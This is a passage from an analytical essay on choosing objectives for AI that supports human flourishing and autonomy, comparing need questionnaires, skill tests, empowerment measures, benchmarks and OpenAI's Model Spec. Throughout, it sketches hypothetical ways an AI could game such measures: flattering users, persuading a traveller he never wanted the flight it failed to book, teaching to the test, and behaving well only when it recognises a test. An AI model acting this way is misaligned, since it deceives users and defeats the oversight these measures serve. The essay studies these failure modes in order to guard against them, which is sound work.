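The scale would have the clearest advantage where the person eventually notices the harm. It would be less useful for the conspiracy theorist. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships over them. A man in this position might honestly answer that his decisions reflect what he really wants. Only his relatedness scores might reveal a problem, and an AI could raise those by introducing him to people who share his theory.

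Small harms could also disappear in an overall score. The difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found, 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, equals about 0.13 points on the BPNSFS's five-point scale. If scores on all four statements about relatedness satisfaction fell by that much, the average of all 24 answers would fall by only 0.02. An equal rise in scores on the four statements about competence satisfaction would cancel the fall.

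But flattery might not produce that rise in competence. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of it did not lead people to rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person. In the older experiments, praise for a specific skill raised felt competence within an afternoon, but agreement about personal dilemmas may not change how people see themselves in general. This is mildly reassuring for a need scale because it suggests general self-assessments are harder to inflate than ratings of a conversation.

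A need scale covers a person's wider life, which makes it harder to inflate but also harder to train on than a thumbs-up for a particular reply or conversation. Between two need questionnaires, a person may exchange hundreds of messages with an AI, change jobs and catch flu, and developers can't tell from her score which of these mattered. They could more easily compare whole versions of an AI by giving each to a different group for several weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction, they would need about 400 people per group, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Such a comparison might have given OpenAI a reason to hold back the GPT-4o update, if the flattery had affected people's lives within the test period.

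Nobody had trained any of these AI systems to raise need scores. A system with that objective would score worse if it lied about the traveller's ticket, but it could still ask whether he really wanted to travel in such bad weather, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment also learned to do. If this persuaded him that he would rather stay at home, he would have no reason to feel frustrated, and the AI would never have to admit that it had failed to book the flight.

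## Other measures and proposed objectives

Measures that check a person's situation, instead of asking about it, could correct some of the errors in need scores. For example, the traveller whose AI never booked his flight may be content at home, but anyone who looked for his ticket would find none. An AI could learn to exploit these measures too, though usually by different means.

### Skills without the AI

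An examiner can check whether a person is as competent as she feels by taking the AI away and setting her a task. Ines would do well on the BPNSFS but badly in a pruning test if her guardian couldn't correct the trees before the examiner saw them. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest judging an AI partly by "scaffolded success", which means helping a person finish a task while building the skill she needs to do it alone later, or to monitor and control the AI at an expert level.

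Monitoring matters most for work that people may never do by hand again. An examiner could plant a few errors in AI-written code and count how many a programmer found. The software students who relied most on AI would probably have failed such a test, although they could often produce working programs.

An AI rewarded for test results would teach to the test, as some of the Air Force Academy's professors may have done. Examiners can make this harder by choosing the tasks after the teaching has finished and testing people again months later. But the AI could also increase its reward by changing what people try to learn. For example, it could talk the violin student out of her ambition, so that she would not be tested on the violin.

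### Refusing and leaving

The translator's autonomy score stayed at 4.88 when somebody changed the AI to override her refusals. An auditor could have discovered the change by having her try to skip lunch and checking where the car took her. *Self++* makes it a design requirement that users can decline or override what the system does. When they delegate a task, the system must propose actions for their approval and be able to undo them afterwards. An auditor could test whether a system meets each of these requirements.

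Whether people can refuse an AI's suggestions is more informative than how often they do. Someone who never overrules an AI may be afraid of it, have stopped thinking for himself, or be getting excellent advice. If refusals counted towards the AI's reward, it could increase that reward by making one bad suggestion a day for him to turn down.

An AI could also leave people free to go but make life elsewhere unattractive. Ines might be able to move away, but her friends, her home and the only work she knows are on the estate. An auditor would need to check both whether she could leave and what she would have if she did.

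### Observers, records and written text

Friends and relatives may notice things about a person that he doesn't, such as that he no longer phones his brother or can't cook a meal by himself. But if an AI also arranges their lives, it can influence what they see of his life.

Trained observers can instead rate an AI's conduct, as they do with teachers in some studies. They might record whether it explains its requests, offers choices or puts people under pressure. This would reveal pressure that a person had grown used to. But the translator's AI presents everything as a suggestion and never hurries her, so an observer who had only heard it talk would give it the highest rating.

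*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) recommends combining surveys with records such as healthcare use, sickness absence and participation in community groups. It argues that companies are adopting AI too fast for surveys to keep up, and that records can reveal a change sooner. It also warns that some records are ambiguous. More people may use a support service because they are worse off or because it has become easier to reach. An AI rewarded for reducing sickness absence could make workers healthier or make them afraid to stay at home.

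A language model could also use a person's diary or messages to estimate how far her needs are met. This might pick up complaints that no questionnaire asks about, like those the software students wrote in their open-ended answers. However, she can write only about what she has noticed. If developers train the model to predict questionnaire scores, it will also learn the errors in those scores. And an AI that helps people write their messages would be writing part of the evidence used to assess it.

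### Counting what a person can bring about

A more ambitious idea is to directly measure people's control over what happens to them. *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment, 2020) trains an AI to increase a person's empowerment, which is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states she can reach. If she can reach eight, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The AI doesn't need to know what she wants, so it can't harm her by guessing her goals wrong, but it also can't do better than a helper that knows them.

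Empowerment takes a lot of computing to calculate, so *AvE* uses a substitute that takes less. According to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), this measure depends on how much the final outcomes vary when the person acts at random. It could therefore favour a car with twitchy steering, because random movements of the wheel would scatter the car over a wider area, even though the driver would have less control.

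Heitzig and Potham's own measure counts the goals that a person could achieve. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the probability V that she would reach it if she tried, given her knowledge, her limited ability to plan and other people's behaviour. With the exponent they suggest,

power = log₂(sum of V² over all goals)

Suppose a woman can choose between two buses, each certain to take her to a different town. The sum of the squared probabilities is 1² + 1² = 2, and her power is 1 bit. If each bus instead goes at random to one of two towns, making four towns in all, her best chance of reaching any particular town is a half. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, and her power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore gives an AI a reason to make people's choices more reliable as well as more numerous.

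This measure would detect what the BPNSFS missed in the translator's case. If she could originally spend her afternoon in any of eight ways, she had 3 bits of power over it. Once the AI overrides every refusal, she has none, regardless of what she believes.

Heitzig and Potham's objective also gives an AI a reason to limit its own actions. When they calculate how a person would act, they assume she expects the AI to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out, so the AI can raise her power by making commitments she can rely on. This partly meets Pettit's demand for protection that doesn't depend on a master's goodwill, though a court would still have to enforce the commitments.

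An AI that added up everybody's power might concentrate it in a few people. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by making losses count for more when people have little. With the values they suggest, the AI in effect tries to minimise the total of 1/X across people, where X is the sum inside a person's logarithm. Suppose two people can each secure either of two outcomes, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If one person loses an option, her 1/X rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 however many options the other person gains. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes this an axiom, requiring that some losses of power be too large for any gain by an equally powerful person to make up for.

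To reduce the danger of over-optimisation, their AI chooses actions at random, but is more likely to choose those with better scores. Its designers set how strongly the scores affect the choice. At one setting, it would take an action with an expected score of −1 four times as often as one with −2. This makes it less likely to pursue small, possibly mistaken advantages to extremes. But if a flaw in the measure gave a harmful action a score of −0.1, the AI would, at the same setting, take that action 100 times as often as the one that scored −1.

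Suppose, for example, that a man can work for any of eight employers and his canteen serves one dish, which gives him eight possible combinations, or 3 bits. An AI that assigned him to one employer and expanded the menu to 64 dishes would double his measured power to 6 bits. Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which might exclude trivial differences between lunches. Whoever drew up the list would then decide which kinds of control counted, much as someone writing a questionnaire decides which statements to include.

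Power in this sense also differs from skill. A person with an obedient and highly capable AI can bring about almost anything by asking for it, so she could lose all her skills and still score well. She would then be in trouble if the AI stopped working or somebody else took control of it. An AI that maximised power over a long period would have some reason to prepare her for this, but only if it expected either to happen. Skill tests would therefore still be necessary.

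Heitzig and Potham's assessment is cautious. They think their objective might be beneficial and safer than one that pursues people's welfare directly.

### Tests of the AI's own behaviour

Developers can also test how an AI treats people before anyone depends on it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) covers six kinds of behaviour that affect people's agency, including whether an assistant avoids manipulating users' values. Language models write the users' questions and judge the assistants' answers.

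The assistants available at the time gave low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the behaviour most relevant to Ines. Support for agency did not consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions, so developers apparently can't rely on those improvements to produce it.

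The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues describe, covers seven areas of life and combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a high score in one area makes up less for a low score in another. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43. In the benchmark's first test, which covered 28 models, the weakest areas included faith, character and meaning.

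A behavioural test can detect manipulation even when it works so well that the user never complains. But an AI could learn the style that the judging model scores highly, or behave well only when it recognised a test. Laukkonen and colleagues also point out that current tests of flourishing mostly consist of single questions and answers, while dependence develops over months. For example, a single reply that does a student's homework looks helpful, and the harm is visible only when such replies become a pattern.

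### A mode that people choose

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available mode trained for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. People would have to opt in, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result straight away.

Users of the new mode would choose a role for the AI. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. When the AI disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's stated goals. The user can always overrule it or switch roles.

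Anderson and colleagues propose asking follow-up questions days or weeks later to measure outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals. They would first use the answers to evaluate the AI, and would later train it on them only if the answers proved valid. They suggest using established questionnaires about flourishing and life satisfaction, not need scales.

They illustrate the difficulty with a user who keeps asking whether somebody's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once, but if the AI gives it for weeks, the user may put off facing the truth. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could penalise this, from cheapest to most expensive:

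- Judges score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty instead of settling it too soon.
- A second model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, so the AI gets feedback before the outcome is known.
- Developers compare whole series of conversations and favour those that end in greater clarity or less regret.

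These signals would discourage much of the flattery that thumbs-up ratings reward, since people often regret bad advice once they see its results. They would do less to prevent harm that people never notice. The traveller, for example, has no regrets about the trip because he no longer wants to take it. An AI could also reduce regret by persuading people that things couldn't have gone better, or keeping them from learning about alternatives. Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation during training, and those limits would need evidence from outside the follow-up survey.

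### Mixed indicators and minimum standards

Ruan and colleagues focus more on companies and governments than on individual users. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Relational well-being is close to relatedness, but autonomy and competence are not separate dimensions, so an AI's designers would have to include both among the indicators.

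Their main measure is the "return on flourishing", the change in flourishing divided by the resources used to produce it. An AI maximising this ratio alone would favour compliments over lessons, as the AI in the cost model did.

Ruan and colleagues therefore treat a positive return as necessary but not sufficient. Before an organisation expands its use of an AI system, they would normally require that:

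1. The overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. No feasible alternative would do better.

The fourth condition would count against compliments whose effect wears off, and the fifth would require the organisation to compare them with lessons. The people affected should help set the thresholds, because a company that set its own could choose ones it was sure to meet.

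In an example of how the rule would work, an invented company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. It starts with some departments so that it can compare them with the rest. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, financial security, contact with colleagues and meaning. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the rule, the company would have to redesign the jobs, for example by involving workers in the changes, guaranteeing retraining and leaving important decisions to people, and then test the new design against the same baseline.

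The paper is less consistent about whether an AI should pursue the measure by itself. Ruan and colleagues write that it is not ready to serve as a reward function, and that nobody has yet tested the framework in a field trial. But they also propose building flourishing into the objectives of AI systems with the formula

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit or another conventional target, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. In this formula, enough profit can offset any loss of flourishing, a trade the five conditions are meant to prevent. The conditions are the more useful part of the proposal, and they are better suited to a committee deciding whether to keep a system than to a machine searching for the highest score.

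### Many goals instead of one

Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting users and communities choose what an AI pursues. One person could have a system that follows instructions without question, and another could authorise hers to hold her to long-term goals. Developers would make general models that different groups could adapt, and many institutions would share oversight. A mistaken idea of flourishing would then affect only some people.

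AI developers have begun to consult the public, on a small scale, about the principles their models should follow. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans draft principles for an AI model. The model trained on these principles was less biased than a comparable one and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI has surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed with them, though it rejected some of their proposals as too risky.

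Because long studies are difficult, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest using immediate changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as proxies for later well-being. Training an AI on these proxies is risky, since compliments and trivial choices raise felt competence within minutes. Scaffolded success would be a useful check, because an AI could not pass it just by making people feel capable.

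Letting people choose their own goals also protects them less if the AI can influence the choice. Ines would probably choose the orchard. A community might choose an AI that teaches its children to obey, without the children having any say. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that who has the standing to define flourishing remains an open question, and they don't expect a purely technical answer.

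### Agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version built around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This goal is closer to real autonomy and competence than to the feelings that a need scale measures.

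The Model Spec includes agency as guidance for how models should behave, not as a quantity to maximise. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. A model following this policy would have no reason to reorganise the translator's day for her own good unless she asked it to.

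The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's approach to a user who wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide later as "a decision the user has already made". An AI that maximised need scores would instead have an incentive to stop the user from sending the email if it predicted that doing so would lower their relatedness.

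Mowshowitz likes much of the document but thinks that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model would learn little about hard cases from them. The hard cases for agency are those where help conflicts with learning, such as when a student with a deadline asks for a finished essay. Support for agency is also only a default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. A company that sold finished essays could presumably tell the model not to teach.

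OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training a model to follow it also requires a person or another model to judge whether replies support agency, and those judgements are a proxy that the trained model could learn to exploit. A rule of conduct avoids some of the dangers of a target only if training produces a model that follows the rule rather than one that only appears to.

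### Two ways to train electricians

*Self++* describes a trainee electrician whose glasses display arrows over the panel she is working on. Suppose an AI trains 1,000 such trainees and can either fade the arrows as they learn or keep the arrows permanently for them to follow. Both policies raise the average need score from 3.6 to 4.0. The average mark on a wiring test without the glasses starts at 60 out of 100, then rises to 70 with fading arrows but falls to 45 with permanent ones.

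An AI that added up need scores would rank the policies equally and choose whichever took less effort, probably the permanent arrows. Its designers could add the test marks to the sum, but then they would have to decide how much a mark was worth. If ten marks counted as much as 0.2 points on the need scale, fading arrows would score 0.5 points higher. The AI could close this gap and keep the permanent arrows by praising the apprentices until their need score reached 4.5.

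A minimum mark of 55 would rule out permanent arrows, however much praise came with them. But an AI that maximised need scores subject to this minimum would give no weight to skill above it. It would prefer a third policy that produced a mark of 56 and a need score of 4.3, even though that policy would leave the apprentices less skilled than they were at the start. Setting the minimum at 60 would prevent this but still give no credit for improvement.

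A minimum for each individual is as vulnerable to noise as a rule that maximises the lowest score. Suppose fading arrows improve every apprentice's skill by exactly 10 marks, and luck shifts each test result with a standard deviation of 5 marks. About 80 of the 1,000 would still score lower on the second test than on the first. A rule that nobody may lose skill would reject a policy that helped everyone, unless the examiners retested those 80.

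The designers could instead treat the need score as uncertain evidence. Suppose each policy raises the score by 0.4 points. Before the wiring test, the designers think it equally likely that the apprentices' lives have improved by 0.4 or that only their answers have improved while their lives have got worse by 0.2. The expected gain from either policy is then 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The test changes these probabilities. Suppose a result like the one for fading arrows has a probability of 0.6 if the rise is real and 0.1 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the rise is real becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. If the result for permanent arrows has a probability of 0.05 if their rise is real and 0.4 if it is not, the probability that their rise is real becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4) = 0.11.

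| Rule | Fading arrows | Permanent arrows | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of need scores | +0.4 per person | +0.4 per person | Equal |
| Minimum mark of 55 | 70, passes | 45, fails | Fading arrows first |
| Score as uncertain evidence | Expected gain of 0.31 | Expected loss of 0.13 | Fading arrows first, and permanent arrows are worse than no change |

The last rule rewards skill above the minimum and provides a reason to do nothing when the evidence is bad. It also makes the test valuable, because without the test permanent arrows would have seemed a mild improvement. Designers could make the rule discount very large or sudden rises more heavily, which would weaken the incentive to produce them by flattery.

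However, the result depends on invented probabilities, and the AI must not be able to choose them or to decide which tests the apprentices take. The calculation also assumes that unaided skill matters. If the glasses never failed and every electrician had a pair, losing the skill might be no worse than a sailor forgetting how to navigate by the stars. The designers would have to decide whether unaided skill matters before they could say how likely a low mark would be if an apprentice's life had really improved.

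### Surveillance, paternalism and cost

Measuring people's real skills and freedom may require watching them closely. Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement is difficult and sensitive, but argue that companies already train AI on measures such as engagement, which affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. They ask for follow-ups that are voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy. Ruan and colleagues would keep individual answers confidential and give employers only combined results.

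These are good replies for surveys, but both proposals would collect more than survey answers. Anderson and colleagues also want the AI to watch for signs of trouble, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and Ruan and colleagues would use workforce data in real time. Knowing this much about people would make it easier for an AI to manipulate them as well as help them.

Audits of freedom need much less data. If an AI secretly stopped 1% of people from refusing things, an auditor could ask 300 randomly chosen volunteers to try to refuse something and would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one case. The auditor wouldn't have to monitor anyone else, but would have to keep the AI from learning who the volunteers were.

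Paternalism is harder to avoid because any measure of well-being includes contested values. Anderson and colleagues rely on choice, explanation and the right to overrule the AI, but they concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want these audited too. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals imposed by others. By this standard, a coach who makes a willing apprentice work without her glasses is not paternalistic, but a government that forced every sailor to learn to navigate by the stars would be. People could choose which skills to keep, except for those that others depend on, such as an electrician's.

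Some of Anderson and colleagues' comparisons invite the objection. They mention a therapist, a mentor and a parent who refuses a child sweets. Their proposal lets users dismiss the AI, as an adult can dismiss a therapist or mentor, so those two comparisons fit it better than the parent, whom a child can't dismiss.

Companies might prefer to save money by adding a menu of roles without changing the training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would still tend to please people when instructed to challenge them. This seems plausible, since ordinary safety training did little to correct the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

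People also choose measures partly for how easy they are to compute or collect. The easier-to-compute version of empowerment in *AvE*, the workplace records and the immediate changes in felt needs are all reasonable substitutes for research, but each is further from what the researchers care about. Developers could limit the damage by training on the easier measures and keeping the harder ones, such as unaided tests a year later, for deciding whether to keep the resulting AI. But if they discarded version after version until one passed, they would gradually select for faults that the harder tests miss.
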